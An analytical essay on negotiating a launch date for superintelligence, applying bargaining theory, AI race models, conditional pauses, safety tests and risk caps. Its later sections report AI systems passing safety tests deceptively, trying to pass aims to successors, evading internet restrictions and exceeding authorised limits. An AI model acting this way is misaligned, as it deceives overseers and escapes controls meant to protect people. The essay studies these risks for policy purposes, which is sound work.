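The pace of AI is harder to divide than a budget. A person can spend one dollar on pills and another on soup, but a launch after 3.2 years ends the wait even for people who wanted to wait 17. If half the world's developers waited and the other half launched, the people who wanted to wait would still face nearly all of the danger. The effects of a safe launch or a disaster would also spread beyond the region where it happened. Countries could use different amounts of ordinary AI, but the first superintelligence can arrive on only one date.

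For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest replacing the shares with a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. The theories can make contracts before the draw. In their example, a mine is flooding, with giraffes trapped in one shaft and canaries in the other. Partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals, and each theory most prefers to block a different shaft completely. If neither shaft is blocked, most of both groups survive. That outcome is worth 16 to one theory and 8 to the other, while a coin flip between their preferred options is worth 15 and 7.5, so both theories prefer to block neither shaft.

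A compromise launch date works the same way, because both sides prefer a fixed delay of 8.2 years to a coin flip between 3.2 and 17 years. With equal credences, the marketplace view therefore leads to the same date as the random dictator. The dates differ when credences are unequal, because Kaczmarek and colleagues use credences only to set the shares, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use them to weight the gains. Someone with 75% credence in the person-affecting view would support a delay of 6.2 years on the marketplace view and 5.4 years under the weighted formula with the same lottery. The marketplace view has an advantage here, since the weighted formula counts her credence twice.

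Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a person should draw lots when no contract is possible. One finds this plausible in a case where the draw might require pushing a man in front of a trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the draw would most probably select. The problem does not arise for the launch date, because a contract is possible there.

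### Would a failure to agree lead to a race?

When the parties are people, the fallback depends partly on facts such as who controls the launch date. Nobody in the example would choose an immediate launch, since even people who care only about those now alive would rather wait 3.2 years. If one side fully controlled the date, it would launch when it liked and have nothing to gain from bargaining. An immediate launch makes sense as the fallback only if competing developers would build superintelligence before either side could stop them.

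The heads of two leading AI companies have suggested that rivals might race even though each would prefer a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with these remarks, then uses a model of two competing firms to study when such firms would stop.

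Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. At any moment, the more advanced technology may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms stop development, the danger ends, but they keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time the yearly risk of losing all profits in a disaster matches the yearly rate at which further progress would raise them. For example, if progress would raise a firm's profits by 30% a year while its rival stood still, the firm keeps going until the risk of disaster also reaches a rate of 30% a year. Beyond that point, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to continue, so neither goes further.

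Two rational firms that can see each other clearly would therefore not race to certain disaster, but they might accept enormous risks. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop when the risk of disaster within a year reached about 35%, while two evenly matched rivals could go on until it reached about 55%. (These percentages are new calculations from the published formula and parameters, assuming the paper's discount rate of 0.1 means 10% a year.) The firms consider their own destruction, but not the lives of everyone else or the loss of future generations.

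If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing for ever can become self-enforcing. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival carries on unaware, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the risk always outweighs the profits from further progress, so both firms would prefer to stop together at once. With their parameters and the same reading of the units, firms could still race for ever if news of a stop took more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the risk only just outweighed the profits, the threshold would be about five years. Slow detection therefore seems a weak explanation for a race between AI companies that trust each other, since employees, customers and governments would probably notice a halt much sooner.

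Distrust is a better explanation. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If news takes two years to arrive, their formulas imply that every equilibrium leads to disaster when each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Above about 17%, a rational firm would stop even without knowing whether its rival would follow. Between those levels, the firms might both stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

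Stopping on a shared date requires less trust than stopping first and hoping the rival follows, which is one reason for the two sides to agree on a date. But better monitoring doesn't always help. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If each firm takes more than about 2.3 years to learn that the other has stopped, the two can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather continue until it sees the other stop, so the agreement fails. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

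Armstrong and colleagues (2016) had earlier modelled developers who choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these developers choose only once, so the model leaves out whether firms would stop after seeing their rivals stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, both firms know exactly how dangerous each level of technology is, while real developers disagree about that. A company that thinks the risk is low would keep going after a more worried one had stopped, and it would look much like a crazy type to its rival.

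So a race is a plausible result of failed talks, but it might not take the form of an immediate launch at 20% risk. If racing raised the risk from an immediate launch to 40%, the agreed delay in the example would be 5.4 years, and if racing were certain to kill everyone soon, it would be about six. A more dangerous race lengthens the agreed delay because it makes failed talks worse for people now alive, which weakens their position in bargaining for a short one.

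### Should a fair deal reflect threats?

A side that can make the fallback worse for its opponent than for itself can get a better deal. This is also true when the fallback is a lottery. If the longtermists committed themselves to a 30-year delay if they won the draw, instead of the 17 years they prefer, winning would give them a 97.0% chance of success instead of 97.9%, while people now alive would lose about 240 more expected years. The agreed delay would rise from 8.2 years to 9.6. If the other side committed itself to launching immediately, the agreed delay would fall to 6.9 years.

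Such threats work only if the other side believes them. If the longtermists won the draw, they would still want 17 years, so they would have to bind themselves in advance, perhaps with a treaty that was very hard to end. Delegates for moral theories in one person's mind cannot do this, because a theory always recommends the option it ranks highest. Plant considers whether delegates for a theory with more credence might simply overpower those for a weaker one. He replies that the weaker side could refuse to cooperate on some later decision, so the stronger side usually does better by bargaining. This reply is less convincing for superintelligence, because after a disastrous launch there would be no later decisions.

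There is a strong moral case against rewarding threats. A robber who offers to spare his victim in return for her wallet is offering a deal that leaves both of them better off than no deal, but that doesn't mean he deserves the wallet. Similarly, if the agreed delay is short because a company is willing to gamble with everyone's lives, deriving it from the Nash formula doesn't make it any fairer.

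But it is hard to find a fallback that both sides would accept as fair. Häggström's demand for consent suggests that the fallback should be no launch, since nobody may launch without broad agreement. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure fatal diseases could reply that nobody may keep the dying from treatment. Each claim about rights assumes much of what the two sides dispute. The marketplace view has the same problem, because it works best when ownership is clear, and nobody owns the pace of AI. A lottery between the dates each side sincerely prefers at least treats them alike without settling who has the right to decide.

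When one person is weighing the two views in her own moral reflection, this makes the lottery a better fallback than an immediate launch. She may well expect a race, and she should account for it when predicting what her choices would achieve, but it doesn't justify giving the person-affecting view more weight than she thinks it deserves.

People bargaining with each other also need a deal that both sides will keep. The lottery's 8.2-year deal is slightly worse for people now alive than an immediate launch, so they might prefer to let the race happen. This conflict depends on the example's high death rate. At a death rate of 0.9% a year, they could expect about 1,254 years from the lottery's 11.5-year deal and still 1,120 from an immediate launch. They would then have good reason to accept the fairer deal even if the alternative were a race.

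## Is the result more than splitting the difference?

The simplest compromise is to split the difference, which requires no bargaining theory. In the example, people now alive want a delay of 3.2 years and longtermists want 17, so the midpoint is 10.1 years. The bargaining rules are worth using only if they improve on this.

If failed talks mean an immediate launch, people now alive would reject the midpoint. Waiting until then would lower the probability of catastrophe to 2.1%, but so many of them would die in the meantime that they could expect only about 1,074 years of life, 46 fewer than from launching today. Any delay longer than about 7.7 years would leave them worse off than no deal. These figures and the others for the example below are new calculations from Bostrom's and Binder's formulas.

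The rejection is fragile, though, because it depends on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year. At the observed rate of 0.76%, people now alive would accept any delay up to about 33 years. That limit is somewhat too high, since their death rate will rise as they age, but even a steady 0.9% gives 27 years. At the observed rate they would choose a delay of 8.5 years for themselves, which moves the midpoint to 12.8 years. That midpoint gives them about 148 more expected years than an immediate launch. They would reject the midpoint only if their yearly chance of death were above roughly 2%, more than twice the observed rate. Even at 2.5% they would accept the original midpoint if the alternative were a coin flip between the two sides' dates.

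So the midpoint's trouble is not mainly that one side would walk away from it.

### Splitting the gains instead of the dates

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that also produces a compromise, but bases it on what each side stands to gain. A side's largest possible gain is the most it could get from any deal the other would accept, minus what it gets if the talks fail. The rule chooses the deal that gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gains.

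In the example, with immediate launch as the fallback, people now alive could gain at most 49 expected years, by waiting 3.2 years. The longest delay they would accept is 7.7 years, which gives longtermists their largest possible gain, a 15.7 percentage point increase in humanity's chance of success. A delay of about 4.9 years gives each side 82% of its largest gain. Measuring the longtermists' gain against the 17-year delay they prefer would instead give a compromise of 5.3 years. The shorter delay follows from a principle Rachmilevitch calls independence of non-individually-rational alternatives, which holds that outcomes voluntary bargaining clearly cannot reach should not affect the deal.

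The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule differs from Nash's in one condition. Nash required that removing options nobody chose should leave the deal unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required monotonicity, meaning that if new options let one side do better at every level of gain for the other, that side should not end up with less. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, notes that each rule is the only one that meets its own condition and the three conditions both rules share.

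| If the talks fail | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | Midpoint of the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 4.2 years | 4.9 years | 10.1 years |
| Permanent ban | 5.9 years | 6.8 years | 10.1 years |
| Fifty-fifty lottery between the two dates | 8.2 years | 8.2 years | 10.1 years |
| Immediate launch, with a death rate of 0.76% | 10.4 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |

The two bargaining rules always give dates less than a year apart, while changing the fallback moves the Nash date by up to four years and correcting the death rate moves it by six. The choice of rule therefore matters much less to a negotiator than the fallback or the death rate. But the agreement between the rules doesn't independently confirm that either is right, since they share most of their conditions and use the same forecasts.

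In the bottom row, the midpoint is only about two years later than the bargained dates. This closeness is partly coincidental, because the midpoint stays at 10.1 years whatever the fallback, while the bargained dates move towards it.

### What would make a compromise principled?

A compromise has some claim to be principled if it follows from what each side values and from a no-deal outcome that both have reason to accept as the starting point. There should also be no available policy that both sides would prefer, and neither side should be able to improve its share by demanding more than it wants.

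The midpoint between the two sides' favourite dates ignores how much each side loses by moving away from its own. Around year 10, people now alive lose about 21 expected years from another year of waiting, while humanity's chance of success rises by less than 0.4 percentage points, but the midpoint would be the same if these numbers were reversed. The result also depends on whether one averages dates or risks. People now alive would launch at a 9.8% risk and longtermists at 0.45%. Halfway between those risks is 5.1%, which the example reaches after 6.1 years. Neither moral view gives a reason to average years instead of risks. The midpoint also doesn't take into account what each side would get without a deal, so it gives neither side a reason to accept it.

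In the example, no other delay is better for both sides than the midpoint, because moving the date within the range from 3.2 to 17 years helps one side and hurts the other. But this depends on safety improving steadily. In the earlier case, where the risk stays at 20% for 15 years and only then falls, one side would choose no delay and the other 20 years. The midpoint is ten years, when a launch would be no safer than today. People now alive could expect about 881 years instead of 1,120, and humanity's chance of success would be 79.2% instead of 80%. Both sides would prefer an immediate launch to the midpoint, and both would also prefer a coin toss between no delay and 20 years.

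The philosopher Avishai Margalit illustrates this kind of mistake in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009). Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister famous for compromising, was supposedly asked whether he wanted tea or coffee and answered, "Half and half."

The midpoint's greatest weakness is that it rewards exaggeration. Every extra year that longtermists ask for moves it six months in their direction. If they claimed that there was no background risk, they would have no reason ever to stop waiting, and the midpoint would be infinitely far off. With immediate launch as the fallback, the same claim would move the Nash date by about a week, because the Nash formula depends on how much longtermists gain from delays of around four years, and background risk hardly matters over that period.

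The bargaining rules can still be manipulated by false claims about facts. If people now alive persuaded everyone that their death rate was 5% a year instead of 2.5%, the Nash delay would shrink from 4.2 years to about seven months. Overstating the death rate by accident has the same effect, which is why correcting Bostrom's figure matters. Mortality tables can at least expose a false death rate, whereas nobody can check how long a person really wants to wait. Claims about how fast safety research is progressing would be much harder to check than death rates.

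### Do people have reason to compromise on moral questions?

Someone who thinks her own view of the launch date is right may wonder why she should accept any other date, however fair the formula. Simon May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues that only practical reasons could justify it. In his sense, you compromise when you accept a policy you still think is worse than your own because other people disagree with you. If their arguments convince you that the middle policy is better, you have corrected your view rather than compromised. May thinks disagreement by itself never justifies giving way, even when the opponents are reasonable. On his view, a politician should give way when she would otherwise achieve nothing, but she should pass her whole policy if she has the votes.

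He argues that splitting the moral difference on a hard question is no safer than taking either side, because the middle policy is just as open to doubt. This is a good argument against the midpoint, since someone who can't tell whether 3.2 or 17 years is right has no reason to think 10.1 safer merely because it lies between them.

It is less of a problem for a person who half believes both theories and works out what her own credences support. May says that she should hold whatever position all the considerations, including the risks, favour. If that is a date of 8.2 years, the date is her verdict and not a compromise. The two camps would be compromising, and May's practical reasons for compromise apply to them in full, because neither can set the date alone. But those reasons can disappear, since a company or government that pulled far enough ahead to choose the date would no longer need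 a deal. May grants, though, that a compromise, once made, can bind people who entered it for practical reasons.

*On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013) replies that by compromising we also show respect for people we have reason to regard as our equals in judgment, and acknowledge our own limits as moral reasoners. May had already considered the argument from respect and answered that one can respect opponents by taking their arguments seriously and working with them on other matters, without adopting a worse policy. That seems right as far as it goes, but listening politely does little for a dying patient if the longtermist then imposes a 17-year delay.

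*What does morality require when we disagree?* argues from democracy instead. We have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we disagree with, which is possible only if disagreement can change which policy is right, all things considered. In that case there can also be principled reasons to compromise. The paper groups compromise with voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin. This argument fits the launch date better than the argument from respect, because everyone has to live with the same date. But it supports any fair procedure, and different procedures can give different dates. A majority vote of people now alive would give a launch in about 13 years, while bargaining with immediate launch as the fallback gives ten or eleven years at the real death rate.

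### Checkerboard laws and rotten compromises

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some compromises are wrong even when they are fair and both sides prefer them to defeat. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) describes his example of a country evenly divided over abortion that forbids it only to women born in odd-numbered years. Most people would reject such a "checkerboard" law, even though it reflects the division of opinion and each side thinks it prevents some injustice. Dworkin's explanation was that a state must act with integrity, and the principle used to defend one half of this law contradicts the other half.

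Westmoreland objects that ordinary justice explains what is wrong with the law, without any separate virtue of integrity, because the law violates people's right to equal treatment. Only someone who wants to minimise the number of injustices, whoever suffers them, could accept the law, and they would be applying a single principle consistently, so they would not violate integrity.

On either account, a single launch date is easier to defend than the odd-and-even law because it applies to everyone. But the reasons behind the date could still lack integrity. A government might justify the fourth year of waiting by the value of future generations, then ignore that value when it sets its pandemic prevention budget. To answer Dworkin, it would need to give future people a consistent weight across its policies. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky dates don't supply such a weight because they depend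 on what would happen if talks failed, so a government that used these bargaining solutions might value the future differently on every issue.

Margalit sets a different limit on compromise. He thinks political compromises are mostly good, and that even shabby ones can be worth making for peace. People must refuse only "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. His test case is the acceptance of slavery in the American Constitution, which he judges rotten even though remarkable and often noble people signed the Constitution. A deal on pace would be rotten if, for example, one government demanded the freedom to use AI to terrorise part of its population in return for waiting. Accepting a 7.8% chance that everyone dies would not make a deal rotten by this definition. Some people will find the definition too narrow for such a choice, and Häggström's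 demand for consent comes closer to their objection.

Margalit also distinguishes a full compromise from a mere agreement on terms. In a full compromise, the stronger side might settle for less than it could get, because it wants to recognise the other side's point of view as legitimate. With Bostrom's death rate, people now alive could hold longtermists to 4.2 years by pointing to the race that would follow if talks failed. If they instead accepted the 8.2 years that come from treating the two views equally, that would be a full compromise.

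### Can a policy that neither view ranks first be right?

In a simple case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two theories scores its own top option 1 and the other's top option 0, and both score a third option 0.7. If the disagreement point is zero for both, the Nash solution selects the third option for anyone whose credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. The person knows that, whichever theory is true, a better option was available. An investor who divides her savings between two companies knows the same thing, and her choice is still right given what she knows.

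A middle launch date doesn't need this defence, because mixed moral views rank it first. Someone who thinks one extra percentage point in humanity's chance of success is worth about four years of each living person's expected life would choose 4.2 years in the example on its merits. At 30 years per point she would choose 8.2. The midpoint of 10.1 implies about 57 years per point. A person may believe that, but she needs an argument for it other than that 10.1 is halfway.

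The six-month pause that thousands of people requested in a 2023 open letter was a middle policy without such an argument. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, called it "a watered-down compromise" that nobody really supported. He thought people signed to show support for one of the positions it fell between, such as pausing just before dangerous AI arrives, halting until governments could build a regulator, or stopping entirely. He agreed that six months would give researchers more time to learn to control AI and society more time to prepare, but thought an immediate pause would use that time poorly. He also expected the companies most concerned about safety to be the most likely to obey, and so to lose ground to the others.

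In the running example, a six-month delay is shorter than either side would choose. It would give people now alive about 16 more expected years, but waiting 3.2 years would give them 49, and longtermists would also prefer the longer wait. The comparison is loose, because the letter asked companies to stop training new models, whereas the example is about delaying a launch. Still, it suggests how a coalition can settle on a policy that every faction thinks too weak.

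The vast majority of the differences between the letter's supporters and critics were also about predictions, not values, according to David Manheim, who took part in the debate that Alexander summarised. Half a pause can't satisfy both someone who expects a pause to be useless and someone who expects it to be vital. Manheim was encouraged that most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe, but a date fixed in advance leaves no room for such evidence.

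## Could a pause end on evidence instead of on a date?

A bounded pause ends on a date the parties fix in advance, while a conditional pause starts or ends when specified evidence about safety arrives. A conditional pause can suit people who disagree about the facts, because each expects the evidence to support their view.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both count only people now alive. The optimist thinks a launch today would carry a 2% risk of killing everyone, and the pessimist thinks 50%. With the example's other figures, the optimist wants to launch today and the pessimist wants to wait 7.3 years. But both have the same launch threshold, a 9.8% risk, because the formula for it does not include today's risk. If they agree to launch as soon as the risk is 9.8% or less, the optimist expects the pause to end immediately and the pessimist expects it to last about seven years.

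They could compromise on a date instead. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely would choose a delay of 4.4 years. The next table compares that date with the condition. The calculations are new and assume that researchers can find out the true risk.

| True risk today | Rule | Expected years for people now alive | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch after 4.4 years | 1,250 | 98.8% |
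| 2% | Launch once the risk is 9.8% or less | 1,372 | 98.0% |
| 50% | Launch after 4.4 years | 1,023 | 80.8% |
| 50% | Launch once the risk is 9.8% or less | 1,059 | 89.6% |

People alive today do better if the pause ends on the condition instead of the date, whoever is right. Averaged over the two cases, humanity's chance of success also rises, from 89.8% to 93.8%. Longtermists would therefore prefer the condition, even though the person-affecting side chose the threshold.

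On their own, longtermists would set the threshold at 0.45%. The moral dispute is then about where to set it between 9.8% and 0.45%, and each side can state its demand without first settling how dangerous AI is today. The 4.2-year deal, which assumed a launch today if talks failed, corresponds to a threshold of 7.8%. The 8.2-year deal, which assumed the lottery as the fallback, corresponds to 3.2%.

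Ending the pause on evidence does not narrow the moral gap, since the risk still takes 13.8 years to fall from one threshold to the other. Forecasts still matter in two ways. People who expect different rates of safety progress have different thresholds, and the bargain depends on how bad the fallback is. If the risk today is 50% and the fallback is immediate launch, the Nash solution is a threshold of 6.1%, because people now alive have more to lose from failed talks at that level of risk.

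### Tests in place of a calendar

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and also show people how dangerous it is. Bostrom models these effects separately in an extension of his two-phase model, where safety progress speeds up once a capable system exists. Nobody knows the system's probability of causing a catastrophe when it first appears, and he treats 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true probability on the same schedule in every case. Each time the probability has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

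After each result, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the odds on the seven levels. Bostrom does not print the resulting figures, but they are easy to calculate. By the first test, research has already cut the average risk by a fifth, from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Three passes in a row lower it to 8.5%, below the example's 9.8% threshold.

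Bostrom solves the problem by working backwards in steps of 0.05 years, about 18 days. At each step the decision-maker can launch or keep waiting, perhaps for another test. The resulting policy assigns "launch" or "wait" to every combination of date and test record. He compares it with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same seven possibilities but never sees a test.

The policy has a higher expected value than a fixed date because it leads to an early launch when the system keeps passing its tests and a late one when it keeps failing. The gain comes sometimes from a shorter average wait and sometimes from a lower risk at launch. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the launch typically comes within a year or two. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that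 real tests could also steer safety research in better directions.

The tests are rare because he ties them to progress. In the scenario that starts with rapid progress, the first test comes after about two months, the second after seven months and the third after 1.7 years. The next is more than four years later. Evidence therefore arrives quickly while the system is improving quickly, but becomes scarce when the two sides are most likely to disagree about whether to keep waiting.

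Bostrom acknowledges that such tests usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with the lower risk passes 90% of the time and one with the higher risk 80%, so it would take about 20 straight passes to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten. If the level of risk stayed constant, ruling out a risk above 9.8% with 95% confidence from test results alone would take about 30 straight passes, and ruling out a risk above 0.45% would take about 670. A longtermist who insisted on that standard of proof would in practice be asking for something close to a ban, unless researchers found better evidence than passing tests, such as an understanding of how the system works inside.

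A more serious problem is that a dangerous system might pass on purpose. Kokotajlo's worry about systems that conceal their aims applies here, because Bostrom's test relies on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. If systems of the two most dangerous types always passed, three passes would leave the average risk at 24% instead of 8.5%. A decision-maker who wrongly trusted the tests would launch at more than twice the risk she meant to accept.

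### Who bears the uncertainty, people who wait or people at risk?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four ways the US government could impose a condition on companies. The project calls these options tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | That no computing power goes to training |
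| Compute floors | Use at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips, and whether they publish the safety work |
| Lag | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Keep the existential risk from each company below 1% a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

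The project would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk cap, using only one of the two options in between. Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off work on more powerful models as safety research, since rivals would see the results. Like a conditional pause, the lag can appeal to people who doubt that AI research will speed itself up. It slows development most when that happens, so they can accept the rule expecting it to affect them little.

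Only the risk cap sets a condition on danger itself. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates. A company could then move faster when the safety evidence was strong, which matters to anyone who gives weight to the deaths that occur during a delay. It could also lower its risk without slowing down, for example by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor.

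The 1% figure comes from a worked example. The project supposes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that automates all programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. A risk cap could lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project's staff admit that the cap is enormously high compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Both moral views in the running example would reject a launch at 40%, although a takeover might not kill everyone. The example's figure reflects what one country could do in a race.

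*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines a cap of this kind with a limit on delay. It concerns a company that divides its growing stock of chips among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The ceiling suits people who favour caution. Gan includes the deadline because a rival might catch up, but it also suits the impatient, since it would protect people who might die during a longer wait.

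Gan then works out when a regulator can keep both promises. In his main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research, so research must halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip is devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The limit is 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted year of delay.

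That looks comfortable, but it assumes that safety research is as productive as in Gan's central case, and nobody has measured its productivity. The 17.2 months is also a minimum, because a company that puts every chip into safety research cannot develop the final model. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year on safety research alone and then repeat the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the same development work then needs only an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest go to safety research. The next table gives his results, along with minimum times at lower productivity calculated from his formula.

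| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's central case | Minimum time for safety work | Can the regulator promise both? | Total risk under Gan's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 months | Yes | 2% |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, but only just | 8% |
| 60% | 29 months | Unknown | |
| 50% | 34 months | No | |

The total risk at full speed is 75%, so even 8% is a large improvement. It is close to the risk that people now alive would accept in the running example, though Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of control, which need not mean extinction. Longtermists would want a much lower figure. Under the plan, customers get no service until month 30 and lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

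Gan took the 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he says his figures are not estimates. He inferred the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause would achieve the project's fall in risk from 75% to 40%. Other forecasters put the risk much lower. He shows that a lower starting risk leaves the productivity limits unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion, but this result would not help if the assumed productivity were wrong.

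The ceiling also protects people less than it seems to, because a company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% total risk of catastrophe. The much lower figures come from Gan's plan, not the two promises. Longtermists would do better to bargain over a budget for total risk, which Gan says would limit that risk directly.

In his comparison of rules, a ceiling fixes the level of danger but lets the delay vary. If safety research were half as productive as in the central case, keeping the ceiling would take 25 months of delay, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52 months. With a fixed date or a fixed division of chips, the delay is set and the danger varies instead. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the total risk by 5.4 percentage points and the lag would raise it by 16.8, because people would spend longer exposed to models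 that were already dangerous. Longtermists therefore have reason to prefer the ceiling, while people who may die waiting have reason to prefer a rule that fixes the delay.

A conditional pause can also start too late. In Gan's scenario, the monthly danger at full speed does not pass the ceiling until month 13, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A one-year pause at the start would cut the total risk to 15%, while one that began after about month 17 would do more harm than good. Pausing early is better here, contrary to Bostrom's advice to pause late, because Gan assumes in this case that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results carry over fully to stronger models. If productivity tripled and half the knowledge became useless, the best time to start would be month 9. In both cases, waiting for visible danger would mean pausing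 too late.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Companies usually know more about their own systems than a regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should set rules when this is the case. In their model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, but scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may also suffer less than society from harm or gain more from success.

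An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows and expects to learn. As new evidence arrives, the cap rises faster or slower.

Their first theorem is that this cap gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns and across a broad class of preferences it might have. The firm cannot go faster than the regulator would. If it chooses to go slower, it does so to be able to stop if bad news comes, and society has at least as much reason to want this. So the regulator doesn't need to find out what the firm knows.

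According to the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That makes it attractive for a deal between two sides, because a deal is worth little to one side if the other will soon want to reopen it.

But the theorems assume one regulator with one measure of what is good for society. Two bargaining parties would first have to agree on such a measure. They might agree, for example, that one percentage point of humanity's chance of success is worth four years of each living person's expected life. At that rate, a 4.2-year delay is best. A regulator could then use the rate to set a speed limit. The theorems include nothing to stop the parties from renegotiating the rate if one of them later gained a stronger position.

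The firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also loses whenever the technology turns out to be harmful, even if it loses less than society does. A company that could profit from a dangerous system would not slow down voluntarily. The firm in the model also has no competitors, but competition has undone the most prominent promise of a conditional pause.

### How developers have treated their own conditions

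Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safety and security measures each would require. The company promised to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

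In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its reasoning, in passages from the new policy in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument, since a firm that stops alone can fall behind without ending the danger. But a developer that accepts the argument would have reason to abandon any promise to pause alone, however strong the evidence of danger.

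*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Under earlier versions, it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, the pledge depended on what competitors did as well as on safety, and people who relied on it had misunderstood it. On either reading, a threshold that one side can move by itself gives the other side very little in a bargain.

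Developers have nevertheless paused in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause, but it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

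The next pause came within a month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents on government websites and reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed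 within its authorised limits.

These episodes show that companies can stop quickly when the evidence is embarrassing or alarming enough, even without a binding promise. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again. The completed pauses also lasted weeks, while the shortest delay either view would choose in the running example is about three years. Even if risk fell as fast as in Bostrom's burst, a two-week pause would cut a 20% risk only to about 19%.

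Passing a threshold did not always stop a release either. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the top category in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Restricting access may have been a reasonable response to that danger, but it would not satisfy someone who had agreed to a deal believing that reaching the threshold meant a halt.

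### Who judges, and who can move the threshold?

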